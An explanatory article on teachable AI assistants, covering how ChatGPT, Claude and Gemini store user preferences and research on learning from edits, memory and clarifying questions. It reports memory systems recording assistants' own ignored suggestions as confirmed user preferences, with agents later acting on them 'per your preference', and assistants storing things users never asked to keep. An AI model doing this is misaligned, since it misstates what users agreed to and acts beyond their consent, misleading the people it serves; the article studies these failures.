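# Teachable AI assistants: how users train a personal co-pilot and what can go wrong

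## What a teachable assistant is

A teachable AI assistant changes how it behaves toward a person based on what that person has told it, shown it or corrected. Most now run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text and able to answer requests in ordinary language, write documents and operate other software. People often call an assistant a co-pilot when it works beside someone on that person's own tasks. *Modeling and Optimizing User Preferences in AI Copilots* (Afzoon, Jahanandish and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers use the word and defines co-pilots as interactive systems that help knowledge workers in real time, on particular tasks, under human guidance.

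A teaching signal is anything from the user that the assistant learns from, such as an instruction, a correction, an edit to a draft, a demonstration, a rating, or even a reaction.

Suppose a manager working on a quarterly report tells the assistant, "keep reports to one page". The assistant shortens the draft, and it shortens the next quarter's report without a reminder. A few weeks later, the manager uploads forty job applications and asks the same assistant for a shortlist. The manager has never said whether the one-page rule applies to job applications. Perhaps the assistant should keep its notes on each candidate shorter. It could also count a two-page CV against an applicant, and the manager, who sees only the shortlist, might never find out.

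### One user's teaching and everybody's feedback

Companies also train their models on feedback pooled from many people. They collect ratings and comparisons of answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers of the kind these people preferred. Everybody gets the same model, so the manager's preference for short reports has little effect on it. If most raters prefer thorough reports, the manager gets thorough reports too.

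*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a personalised agent from an ordinary one by adding one term to the agent's policy. An ordinary agent chooses its action $a_t$ at step $t$ with a policy $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t)$, where $s_t$ is the situation outside the agent, such as the request and any tool output, and $h_t$ is whatever the agent has accumulated internally so far. A personalised agent uses $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$, where $p_u$ stands for the preferences of user $u$. The same task can then have different outcomes for different users, which the paper includes in its definition of personalisation. The agent's success is measured by a reward $R_u$ that reflects this user's satisfaction, whereas pooled training uses a single standard for everyone.

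In practice the agent never has $p_u$, only an estimate, $\hat{p}_u$, which it computes from its data about the user. Teaching can fail because this estimate is wrong. It can also fail when the estimate is right, because the formula doesn't specify which tasks a preference should affect, and the policy has to determine this. For example, the agent could correctly learn that the manager wants one-page reports, then wrongly apply that preference to the applicants.

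The same remark can contribute to both kinds of learning. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves "Improve the model for everyone" on. OpenAI also learns from the standing instructions people write for ChatGPT, for example to teach the model to adapt to them "without overdoing it", according to its *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* explains that human reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones.

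So the manager's remark may change how the manager's own assistant behaves tomorrow and, combined with remarks from many other users, slightly change the model that everyone receives some months later. Only the first effect makes the assistant teachable. How far a user can have one effect without the other depends on the company. ChatGPT has separate switches for memory and training. In Gemini the two are linked. *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026), a comparison of five products, points out that Gemini's memory works only while the user lets Google save activity, which Google also uses to train its models.

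### The teaching loop

Xu and colleagues describe personalisation as a closed loop, in which the agent's estimate of the user shapes its actions and their results refine the estimate. Splitting the loop into five steps makes it easier to follow the manager's sentence through it.

The manager gives a signal by typing "keep reports to one page", which the system must interpret. "Reports" might mean this quarterly report, every report, or anything long that the manager has to read, and a page might be 500 words or a sheet of A4 with two charts on it. The system then stores a version of its interpretation, perhaps as the entry "User prefers one-page reports". When a new request arrives, the system applies the entry by selecting text to include in the model's input, and the model weighs that text against the request. The manager may then send the report on, cut it further, complain or say nothing,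 and any of these reactions can become the signal that starts the next round.

Signals differ a good deal in how much interpretation they need. An explicit preference, which the user states outright, needs the least. Xu and colleagues note that such statements are highly informative but sparse, so developers often fall back on implicit preferences, which a system infers from behaviour. According to Afzoon and colleagues, asking people for ratings and comparisons takes effort and tires them, while clicks, eye movements and edits need almost no effort from the user but raise privacy problems and carry less information. If the manager had silently trimmed a two-page draft to one, that might express the same general wish as the instruction, or it might equally mean that this particular reader was in a hurry.

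Xu and colleagues distinguish historical data, which the system has before a task begins, from interaction data, which the user produces during it. Historical data describe who the user is, and interaction data guide what to do now. The two can conflict, as when the manager asks for full detail on one occasion and the assistant has to decide whether the request is an exception or a new rule.

A mistake early in the loop is hard to detect from the final result. The manager gets the same quarterly report whether the system stored "wants one-page reports" or "wants everything on one page", so approval of the report doesn't show which entry is correct. The two entries produce different results only when a different sort of task arrives, and by then the wrong one may have a record of apparent success.

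### Three places to keep what the user taught

Where an assistant stores a lesson largely determines how long the lesson lasts and what the user can do about it.

| Place | How long a lesson lasts | Who can read it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Until the chat ends or outgrows what the model can take in | The user, by scrolling up | Say otherwise, or start a new chat |
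| Memory | Across chats, until someone changes or deletes it | The user, at least in part, and the company | Edit or delete the entry, along with any other copy the system draws on |
| The weights | Until someone retrains, replaces or removes them | Nobody, as sentences; people have to test the model's behaviour | Retrain the model, or remove weights that serve only this user |

A language model works from the text in its input, which within a chat includes the earlier messages. This is why the manager can say "one page" at the start and still get one page twenty minutes later, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

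Memory doesn't change the model either. It is text or data about a user that a system keeps outside the model and adds to the model's input in later sessions. The manager and a colleague who likes forty-page reports can use the same model at the same time and get different results, because the system adds different text to each request. This makes a lesson easy to store and fairly easy to inspect, but the lesson works only if the system retrieves the right text and the model follows it.

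A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine its behaviour. A lesson stored in the weights does not need to be retrieved, but there is no sentence to look up, and deleting the conversation it came from does not remove it. Pooled training changes the weights that everyone shares. To teach the model one person's preferences, developers can instead add a small set of extra weights for that user, called a per-user adapter.

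Conversations and memory are no longer clearly separate. ChatGPT can draw on past chats directly, so a remark in a chat that ended months ago may still affect an answer today. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The same is true of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, according to the company's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

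Who can read the assistant's memories can be a delicate question at work, too. If the manager uses Claude through an employer's Team or Enterprise plan, the plan's owners cannot open the manager's individual memories in the product, but Anthropic includes memory entries in the data that administrators can export.

### From taught commands to taught preferences

People were teaching personal assistants before language models could converse well. *Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2016) describes the Learning by Instruction Agent, which users could teach new commands in plain English. The agent came with a fixed set of basic procedures and a parser, a program that translated each sentence into those procedures. When it could not translate a command, it asked the user to explain the command as a sequence of steps. For instance, a user might explain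 forwarding an email as opening a new message, copying the text across and filling in the address.

The agent also generalised a little. After a user taught it to "forward an email to Alice", it could correctly interpret "forward this email to Bob". In a study with email tasks, users taught it new commands of their own accord, which significantly reduced the time they needed. They could teach it procedures made up of steps it could already perform, but a list of steps is a poor way to express a standard for judging a result, such as "Keep reports to one page".

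Four years later, a team at Amazon's Alexa division worked on the narrower problem of phrases that mean something only to the speaker. Voice assistants of the time answered unfamiliar phrases with replies like "Sorry, I don't know that". *Interactive Teaching for Conversational AI* (Ping, Niu et al., 2020) describes a "Teachable AI" system that asked for a definition instead. If a user said "set an alarm for my baseball practice", it would ask when the practice was, set the alarm, and store the answer for reuse.

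The system used three trained models. One found the part of the sentence that Alexa could not interpret and determined whether it was worth asking about. Another extracted a definition from the user's reply, and the third selected the next step in the dialogue, such as asking again or giving up. Much of the design deals with users who don't teach clearly. Someone who says "set the lights to, never mind" is cancelling the request, so the system should not ask what "never mind" means. Other users answer the question with a new request about the weather, or hedge between red and orange. The system also had to connect every definition to an action that Alexa could already perform, so users could teach it new names for things but no new kinds of behaviour.

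AutoGen's teachable agent, from 2023, is much closer to present products. AutoGen is an open-source framework for building applications out of language-model agents. AG2's *AutoGen's Teachable Agents* explains that users have to repeat what they teach in a chat because it disappears when the chat ends. The teachable agent saved short notes, called memos, in a database and fetched the relevant ones into later chats. A second agent decided what to save and reworded it, which could delay each response by up to a few seconds.

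Users could teach this agent facts, preferences and skills. In an example of teaching a preference, the user asks for summaries of abstracts as three short bullet points covering the title, the innovation and the key results, and the agent uses that format unprompted in a later chat. In an example of teaching a skill, the user gives the agent puzzles such as changing one number in 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 so that the total becomes 99. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the agent, solved such puzzles only 32% of the time. The user taught it to take the difference between the two totals (27), divide it by a number on the left that goes into it evenly (9), and add the result (3) to the number multiplied by 9, which changes the 4 to 7. AG2 reports that the success rate rose above 95%.

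In the page's example of teaching a fact, the user tells the agent that Meta released Vicuna, a language model. The page does not mention that this is false. A group of mostly academic researchers released Vicuna, building on a model from Meta. The agent thanks the user, saves the claim and repeats it as fact in a later chat. AG2 has since marked some of the components as deprecated and plans to remove them, but current assistants have a recognisably similar design, storing notes outside the model and retrieving them in later chats.

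Language models removed the need for fixed commands. The two older systems had to tie each lesson to an item on a list of available actions. A language model can use a sentence such as "keep reports to one page" as written and interpret it anew each time, so users can teach it tone, taste and standards. But removing the list also removed a safeguard. The older systems were built to detect when they could not connect a lesson to an action and ask the user about it. A language model will usually produce something plausible from any note it receives, even if the note is false or irrelevant to the task.

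### What the main assistants offer in late 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now have roughly the same four features: standing instructions, automatic memory, projects and connected accounts. The details below come mainly from the companies' own pages, which are sometimes inconsistent. When Vonk checked in September, OpenAI's pricing page listed projects only on paid plans, but its help page listed them on every plan.

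**Standing instructions** are text that the user writes once and that the system adds to every chat. ChatGPT allows 1,500 characters on its Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, according to OpenAI. Gemini has "Instructions for Gemini", which is called "Saved info" in some countries. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples like "Always give me vegetarian recipes". Claude has an equivalent for each account.

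**Automatic memory** needs no such effort. The newer version of ChatGPT's memory continually updates a broad summary of the user, drawing on past chats and, depending on plan and region, on files and connected apps. An older version, which some users can still choose, keeps a list of separate items. Claude has moved roughly the opposite way. Until this summer, it condensed conversations into a summary every 24 hours, but it now saves individual topics during the chat. Anthropic announced the change in August in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Memory is on by default for Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, though by default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as the user's health or religion.

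In November, Google began rolling out Memory summary, a page where Gemini users can read, edit and delete what the system has stored about them, sorted under headings such as work, relationships and preferences. The page is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan. However, Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working on a free account outside the country, so the official limits don't fully describe who has access.

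**Projects** are folders with their own instructions and files. In ChatGPT, project instructions override the user's general ones, and a user can choose "project-only" memory, which stops information from passing into or out of the project, according to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*. Claude gives each project a separate memory, and free users can have up to five projects. Gemini has notebooks for organising projects, and Google is replacing its "Gems" (small assistants with a fixed brief) with "skills".

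**Connected accounts** give an assistant material the user never typed into it. Eligible Gemini users can link Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube and their search history, and can turn off the resulting personalisation for a single chat. ChatGPT connects to services such as Gmail, Slack and Google Drive. Since 27 October, it has also connected to iCloud mail and calendars on every plan. Vonk found that Claude's standard connections are also free.

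Some of these products also act while the user is away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 29 September introduced "dots" for some subscribers to the more expensive plans. These always-on agents have their own cloud computer and keep working on a goal between conversations. Claude's agent for longer tasks, Cowork, shares its memory with ordinary chat when it runs in the cloud. Anthropic gives the example of an update for the user's manager, which Cowork can draft the way the manager prefers.

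Whether the manager's sentence about reports is included with the request to shortlist the forty applications depends largely on where the manager put it. If it is in ChatGPT's standing instructions, it is included with every request, unless the applications are in a project with its own instructions. If it is in the instructions of a project for quarterly reports, it is used only in that project. If the manager just mentioned it in an ordinary chat, the memory system determined whether it was saved and in what words. The manager can check the memory summary, but OpenAI cautions that the summary may leave things out.

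## How a user's words and actions become stored preferences

An instruction such as "Keep reports to one page" is easy to store because the manager has already put the preference into words. Often, though, the manager only trims a draft, clicks a thumbs-down button or forwards the report without comment, and the memory system has to turn that action into a sentence it can use later. Even when users say what they want, the system usually rewrites it, which can change the meaning.

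### What each signal costs and reveals

The manager could teach the one-page preference in at least six ways.

| Signal | What the manager does | Effort | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Types "keep reports to one page" | One sentence | Which reports, and for how long |
| Correction | Reads a two-page draft and replies "too long, one page please" | Reading the draft, then one sentence | Whether this applies to later drafts |
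| Edit | Cuts the draft to one page | Several minutes, though the manager needs the shorter text anyway | Why those parts went |
| Demonstration | Writes a one-page report, or uploads an old one | A whole document, unless one already exists | Which of its features matter |
| Rating | Clicks thumbs down | One click | What was wrong |
| Silent reaction | Stops reading halfway | None | Nearly everything, including whether the draft was the cause |

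An instruction covers only what the user thinks to mention. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that people may not list all their preferences, or even be aware of them. The manager might never mention disliking charts but still delete every one. Unlike an instruction given in advance, a correction comes with a failed draft, so the system has an example of what "too long" means.

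Developers like user edits because they cost nothing extra to collect. Companies usually pay people to compare pairs of answers, but users edit drafts anyway because they need the finished text. Misra and colleagues assume that this need makes the edits reasonably good evidence of what users want.

Silent reactions also take no extra effort, but they are easy to misread. *MAPLE* (Piskala, 2026), a proposed design for assistants that learn about their users, gives the example of an engineer who skips introductions because she is short of time, not because she finds them condescending.

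### Writing a memory, step by step

Many memory systems follow roughly the same procedure. They look for lasting information in a message, extract it as a short note, and compare that note with the ones they already have. They then add the new note, merge it with an existing one, or use it to replace one. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Mem0, which extracts important facts from each new exchange, finds stored entries with a similar meaning, and adds, updates or deletes entries.

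Most messages contain nothing worth keeping. In Piskala's example, a system should ignore the engineer's remark that she is "grabbing coffee" but store the fact that she is switching from one machine-learning tool to another. The manager's sentence is harder to classify because it doesn't include "always" or "from now on", and the manager typed it while working on one particular report. The manager will have to repeat it next quarter if the system treats it as a one-off, but a system that treats it as lasting may apply it to documents the manager wasn't thinking of. The assistant could ask, though that would interrupt the manager. If the sentence came from an email that the manager had pasted into the chat, it might express someone else's preference.

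If the system keeps it, the model has to write a note, and several plausible notes would each go wrong in a different way.

| Possible note | What it wrongly keeps or loses |
|---|---|
| "User prefers concise writing" | Loses both the limit and the word "reports", so it could affect emails or the forty job applications |
| "User wants one-page reports" | Keeps the limit, but turns a remark about one report into a general rule |
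| "User wants the third-quarter report on one page" | Keeps the context, but is little use in the fourth quarter |
| "User asked for a shorter report" | Keeps the event and loses the length to aim for |

The system then compares the new note with existing ones. Suppose the manager asked in spring for full cost details in reports to the board, and the system stored that. If the search fails to connect the two notes, the system adds the new one, and the model may later receive both with no indication of which takes priority. If the system replaces the old note, the board loses its cost details. The system could also merge the notes into "one-page reports, except for the board", which is sensible and might well be right, though the manager never said it.

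*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that plain notes lack the information an assistant would need to settle such cases. A note doesn't show whether it rests on ten explicit statements or one stray remark, where it applies, or whether it is still current. Overwriting a note also erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one the user has withdrawn.

Their system writes each entry in four fields: claim, evidence, scope and status. The manager's sentence might become "wants reports on one page | evidence: one instruction in October | scope: quarterly report | status: active". In one of the paper's examples, a user orders oat milk for a single delivery, and the system keeps the exact quantity but doesn't apply it to later orders. In another, a user retracts a liking for spicy food, and the system stops using it to choose restaurants. The system also keeps the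 original conversations and rewrites its entries from them when a new request arrives, so a bad entry can be corrected.

Lu and colleagues report that this beat other memory systems on two benchmarks, in one of which a language model played the user. But the four fields are still a model's interpretation. The team trained the system on entries that other models had written, and checked their format but not whether they were true.

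Ordinary systems lose the limits on a preference even when the user states them. Chen and colleagues invented conversation histories in which a user accepted a proposal with a limit, such as letting the assistant automatically accept invitations, but only from painting-class friends. They inspected what two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored. Hermes kept the limit in 59% to 73% of the arrangements it remembered, depending on the underlying model. OpenJarvis, which extracts facts one turn at a time, kept it in 4% to 11%.

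### Learning from edits

When the manager silently cuts a draft, the assistant has two texts and no explanation of the difference. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, had a language model write the explanation. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When a new document arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier documents (up to five) and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them.
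2. The model combines these into one description of what the user wants and writes a draft, $y_t$, to fit it.
3. The user edits the draft into $y'_t$. The system calculates the cost $c_t = \Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$, the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.
4. If the cost is above a threshold, the model writes a new description of the preference that best explains the edit, and the system stores it with the document. Otherwise the system stores the description it has just used.

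The threshold exists because a model that has to explain an almost untouched draft tends to infer that the user has no preferences, when the draft already met them. The aim is to minimise total editing over time, $\sum_t c_t$. The model's weights don't change, and the user can read and correct the descriptions.

Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks, writing summaries and writing emails, with 200 documents for each and GPT-4 playing the user. The simulated user's hidden preferences varied by document type, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news articles. Compared with an assistant that learned nothing, the best version of CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Two simpler methods inferred one general preference for all documents, the same mistake as turning "one-page reports" into "prefers concise writing". On the summaries,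 they led to 20% and 35% more editing than no learning.

Less editing didn't always mean that the system had understood the preference. In the email task, the version that needed the least editing inferred a description that matched the correct one more closely than the other three only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. As with the manager's quarterly report, acceptable drafts can keep people from noticing that the system has a poor description of what the user wants.

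In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found only a weak link between the quality of the inferred preferences and the amount of editing in this test. They also objected to using edits as evidence, because the assistant's draft influences what the user writes. If the assistant drafts two bland pages, the manager will probably edit them down to one bland page, even if the manager would have written something livelier from scratch.

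Their alternative, PROSE, learns from texts that users write themselves. The model writes its own version using its current description of the user, compares the two, revises the description and tries again. It then splits the description into parts, such as "one page" and "no charts", scores each part from −2 to +2 against the user's earlier samples, and removes those with low scores. If the manager's older reports were full of charts, "no charts" would probably be dropped. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER, again with a language model (GPT-4o) playing the user. But it needs users to write examples, and an assistant is less useful to a manager who has to write the report first.

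Edits can also be used to train a model's weights. Misra and colleagues show that a single edit contains three kinds of feedback. Suppose the manager, in a hurry, cuts a two-page draft to a page and a half. If a developer treats the edited text $y'$ as an example to imitate, the model learns to write a page and a half. If the developer treats the pair as a comparison in which $y'$ beats the original $y$, the model learns that shorter is better, without the assumption that the manager had finished cutting. The developer can also use the edit distance as a penalty, which measures how unsatisfactory the draft was but not how to fix it. They prove that the three approaches have different strengths depending on the user and the data. In tests with simulated users, the most robust approach was to train several versions and choose between them based on the amount of editing.

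All these gains depend heavily on simulated users, and there is much less evidence from real people. Gao and colleagues had three people edit a small set of summaries. The participants left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% when the assistant knew the correct preference. But they were following a preference the researchers had given them, so the study didn't test whether the system could learn a person's own taste.

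Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran similar experiments with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 people. The participants adapted summaries for young children or busy managers. One version of the assistant received the last five pairs of drafts and edits as examples, and another kept a running list of inferred preferences. With simulated users, after one edit both versions beat an assistant that didn't learn, but then they stopped improving. With people, the version that used examples showed no significant improvement across ten summaries.

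The version with the running list improved, but Gröner and Chiou don't trust the result. Only eight people remained in that group, perhaps because its pages loaded slowly, and they seemed to be only deleting sentences. They may have edited less because the summaries got better or because they got tired. Gröner and Chiou conclude that neither method was worth its extra computation.

Some stored notes show what went wrong. The model correctly recorded that the user had "shortened the summary significantly", but included neither the old length nor the new one, and later summaries were no shorter. The notes also included little about which parts people had removed or why. Simulated users were easier to learn from because their style was more extreme and more consistent.

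This small study tested simplified methods. The researchers recruited 76 people but, after dropouts and exclusions, analysed data from fewer than half. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might well record the length. Still, the 31% and 73% reductions are poor forecasts of what a real manager would save.

### What ChatGPT stored about 80 users

Outsiders can rarely see what a commercial assistant has stored, but European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under this law and donated it. ChatGPT had created memories for 65 of the 80 users, 2,050 in total.

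The paper reports that ChatGPT created 96% of these memories "unilaterally". The researchers searched the message before each memory for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". They found at least one of these terms in 84 cases (4%) and counted the rest as unilateral.

This keyword test is narrow. Neither "Keep reports to one page" nor "from now on, use British spelling" contains any of those words, though the person typing the second clearly wants the assistant to remember it. The terms listed in the paper are all English, but 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. A keyword can also appear in an unrelated request, such as one to save a file. So the 96% is the share of memories without a detected request. Some of those users were surely teaching on purpose, but the study can't show how many.

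The figure of 84% for memories "directly grounded" in what users had said is an average word overlap. For each memory, the researchers calculated what share of its words also appeared in the user's messages. The overlap was 47% with the message that triggered the memory and 63% with the user's side of the whole conversation. It reached 84% only when they included memories from earlier conversations. ChatGPT wrote those earlier memories, so a mistake in one could make a later repetition of it look well grounded.

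The researchers' other test is a better guide to accuracy. GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the same material, and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were undeserved, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. In other cases, ChatGPT went beyond the evidence. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, it stored that the user likes Nirvana. That is probably true, but the person might have been looking for a present for a nephew.

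The researchers also used GPT-4o to identify memories that described a mental state, and it flagged 52% of entries. Much of this material is less intimate than it sounds, because the largest category by far was "desires", present in 73% of these entries, and the paper's definition of desires includes ordinary preferences. An entry such as "User prefers one-page reports" would count. Emotions appeared in 14% of the flagged entries, or about 7% of all memories. Some entries were very personal, such as a fear of failure in career decisions, or loneliness despite having friends and family. GPT-4o also classified 7% of all memories as containing specially protected data, most often about health, although OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unprompted. Those labels are less reliable, since human annotators agreed with the model only 74% of the time on personal data.

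On this evidence, ChatGPT rarely made things up but often stored things people mentioned for some other purpose. The study can't show how many of the memories users would have wanted.

### When the assistant's suggestion becomes the user's preference

A memory system may also mistake the assistant's words for the user's. In one conversation history that Chen and colleagues constructed, an assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors over versions read by celebrities. The user ignored this and asked when their passport expires. LangMem, a memory system, then stored the note "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions". When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four models in the test followed the supposed preference without checking, and one justified its choice as "per your preference".

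The benchmark has 160 such scenarios, each in several versions. In one version the user accepts the suggestion, and in another the user changes the subject, but the later request is the same. The agent should act in the first case and ask in the second. Hermes and OpenJarvis stored between 22% and 65% of the ignored suggestions, depending on the agent and the model. They recorded 86% to 100% of these stored suggestions as confirmed information or facts about the user.

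This can happen because the extraction step selects content that might be useful later, such as a suggestion about audiobooks. The usual note format, "User prefers…", doesn't record who proposed the idea or whether anyone agreed to it.

Some memory systems distinguish ignored suggestions from accepted ones much better than others. In a smaller experiment with 40 scenarios, LangMem turned 77% of the ignored suggestions it retained into general preferences, compared with 84% of the accepted ones. MemOS did so for 2% of the ignored suggestions it retained and 57% of the accepted ones.

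Better notes would solve only part of the problem. Even when the models had the complete conversation instead of notes, they handled both versions of a scenario correctly in only 3% to 14% of cases. Chen and colleagues added a check before any consequential action and a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. With full histories, these additions raised the share of scenarios handled correctly from 6% to 56% for one model and from 13% to 49% for another.

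The histories are synthetic, so these percentages don't show how often real users encounter the error. The researchers looked for similar moments in about 1,800 real ChatGPT conversations and found 179 proposals that could have become standing arrangements, roughly one for every fifty replies. Agents that manage calendars and inboxes probably make such proposals more often.

Real users were also less clear than the invented ones. Across all 395 proposals in the sample, including those for a single occasion, people explicitly agreed to 7% and ignored 24%. In 41% of cases they carried on in a way that implied agreement. If an assistant offers to register someone for in-person sessions from now on and the user replies "Email me the schedule and the address", the user has probably accepted this registration, but it is unclear whether they have accepted all future ones.

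### OpenAI's Dreaming

Dash and colleagues studied memories from ChatGPT's older system. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, that system, called saved memories and introduced in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. ChatGPT wrote the memories during the conversation, and they tended to go out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added dreaming, a background process that draws on many past conversations and picks up things the user mentioned in passing. At first it only supplemented saved memories, because it wasn't good enough to work alone.

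Dreaming V3, a new version of the system behind ChatGPT's continually updated summary of the user, began rolling out on 4 June 2026, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026). In OpenAI's example, a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes, after the trip, a memory that the user went there in July 2026. ChatGPT can then go back to recommending restaurants near the user's home. On the memory summary page, users can correct mistakes and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up and when. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to serve free users about fivefold.

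OpenAI evaluates the system on three abilities: carrying useful facts into later chats, following preferences, and staying current as time passes. It reports improvements in all three. It counts instructions and stated constraints ("I'm vegetarian") as preferences, along with facts from which ChatGPT should infer a preference. For example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco should get local suggestions. The three abilities do not include leaving out preferences that the user never expressed or agreed to.

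Dreaming should help with the spring note about cost detail, since a process that reads many conversations together is more likely to detect that two instructions conflict. It also makes the origin of a preference harder to trace. Dash and colleagues could match every saved memory to the message just before it, but a preference that ChatGPT has pieced together from months of conversations may have no such message, and some of the text it came from may be ChatGPT's own suggestions. Chen and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT, so it is unknown how well Dreaming separates those suggestions from what the user said. Hermes, which they did test, also reviews conversations in the background. When it kept suggestions that the user had ignored, it nearly always recorded them as confirmed by the user.

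## When the assistant should ask first and when it must be corrected afterwards

Suppose the manager hands over the forty job applications, and the assistant's memory contains "User wants one-page reports" but nothing about CVs. The assistant could ask whether CV length matters before it starts, or it could go ahead and rely on the manager to object if the shortlist looks wrong. Asking takes a moment of the manager's time, even when the assistant would have guessed right. Going ahead takes none when the guess is right, but a wrong guess is corrected only if the manager notices it.

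*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Meta and Princeton, compares these two ways of learning mathematically and in experiments. Its system, PAHF, searches its memory before acting and asks a question if the request is unclear and it finds nothing relevant. If the user objects after it acts, it adds to or rewrites its notes, much as the memory systems described above do.

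### Not knowing and being confidently wrong

In the model, $M_t^*$ is the user's hidden preferences at task $t$, and $\hat{M}_t$ is the agent's memory, which is its estimate of those preferences. The agent receives an instruction, looks at the situation (such as the drinks on a counter) and chooses an action $a_t$. The best action given the user's true preferences is $a_t^*$. The loss, $L_t = \mathbf{1}[a_t \neq a_t^*]$, is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. The agent should minimize the total loss over $T$ tasks, $\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t$. Every mistake counts the same, so fetching the wrong drink adds as much to the total as rejecting the wrong applicant.

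Sometimes the agent is wrong because it has no relevant information. Liang and colleagues call this "known uncertainty", because the agent can detect the gap and ask. At other times it is "confidently wrong" because its memory contains an answer that doesn't fit. In their example, a user called Kate says her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy and would rather have tea, but the agent brings Coke. A day later it brings tea, but by then she prefers coffee.

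Kate's wish for tea when sleepy is an exception that the note about Coke left out. Her move to coffee is preference drift, a change over time in what the user wants. Drift can make a stored preference wrong even if the user taught the assistant well and the system stored the lesson correctly. If the manager gets a new boss who likes long reports, the one-page rule becomes wrong, but nothing in the assistant's memory shows it.

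### How the mistakes add up

Liang and colleagues call a task ambiguous if the agent's best guess, given everything it knows, has at least a fixed chance of being wrong. The share of ambiguous tasks is $\gamma$, and the user's preferences change at most $K$ times.

If preferences can change and the user never corrects the agent, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of tasks, $T$. In the proof, there are two possible actions, and the right one changes at an unknown moment. The requests look the same before and after, so the agent can't tell when to switch. If the change is equally likely to come at any point, even the best strategy averages about $T/4$ mistakes, or 25 in 100 tasks. An agent that never switches averages about 50. If the user corrects the first mistake after each change, the agent makes only one mistake per change, so at most $K$ mistakes over $K$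 changes.

If the assistant never asks questions, its mistakes grow in proportion to $\gamma T$, because every ambiguous task carries a risk that it can't remove by thinking harder. Each well-chosen question with $m$ possible answers reduces the chance of a wrong action to at most $1/m$ of what it was, so after $k$ such questions the chance is at most $m^{-k}$.

**With both**, the expected number of mistakes is of order

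$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}.$$

For 100 tasks ($T = 100$), 30% of them ambiguous ($\gamma = 0.3$), with two changes of preference ($K = 2$) and three yes-or-no questions for each ambiguous task ($m = 2$, $k = 3$), the formula gives $2 + 30/8 = 5.75$. "Of order" means that the formula ignores constant multipliers, so this result indicates a scale and doesn't predict that a real user would see about six mistakes. The formula is still useful for comparing different numbers of questions.

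| Questions per ambiguous task | Questions in total | Mistakes, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 1 | 30 | 17 |
| 2 | 60 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 90 | 5.75 |

Asking one question per ambiguous task instead of none adds 30 questions and prevents 15 mistakes. Asking three instead of two adds another 30 questions but prevents fewer than four more mistakes. The formula does not penalize questions, so under it, asking more is always better. Liang and colleagues note that the second term becomes negligible if $k$ grows with the logarithm of $T$. In this example, that would mean seven questions per ambiguous task, or 210 in total. Few managers would answer that many questions to get 100 tasks done.

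Memory reduces this burden. Once Kate has named her favourite drink, a request for it is no longer ambiguous, so $\gamma$ falls and the agent asks less. This was also a weakness in the experiments.

### What happened with simulated users

Liang and colleagues compared four agents: one with no memory, one that could ask questions but got no corrections, one that got corrections but couldn't ask, and the full system. They used GPT-4o to run the agents and simulate the users. In the household tasks, 40 simulated users asked a robot to fetch things or put them away. In the shopping tasks, 20 simulated users wanted a product such as a camera, and the agent had to choose one of three or buy nothing. It could ask at most one question per task ($k = 1$).

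The researchers gave the household users unusual preferences so that common sense wouldn't be enough. One user, Alex, usually drinks black coffee but wants herbal tea when drowsy. Shoppers accepted a product only if every listed feature suited them, and many of the wrong options failed on only one feature.

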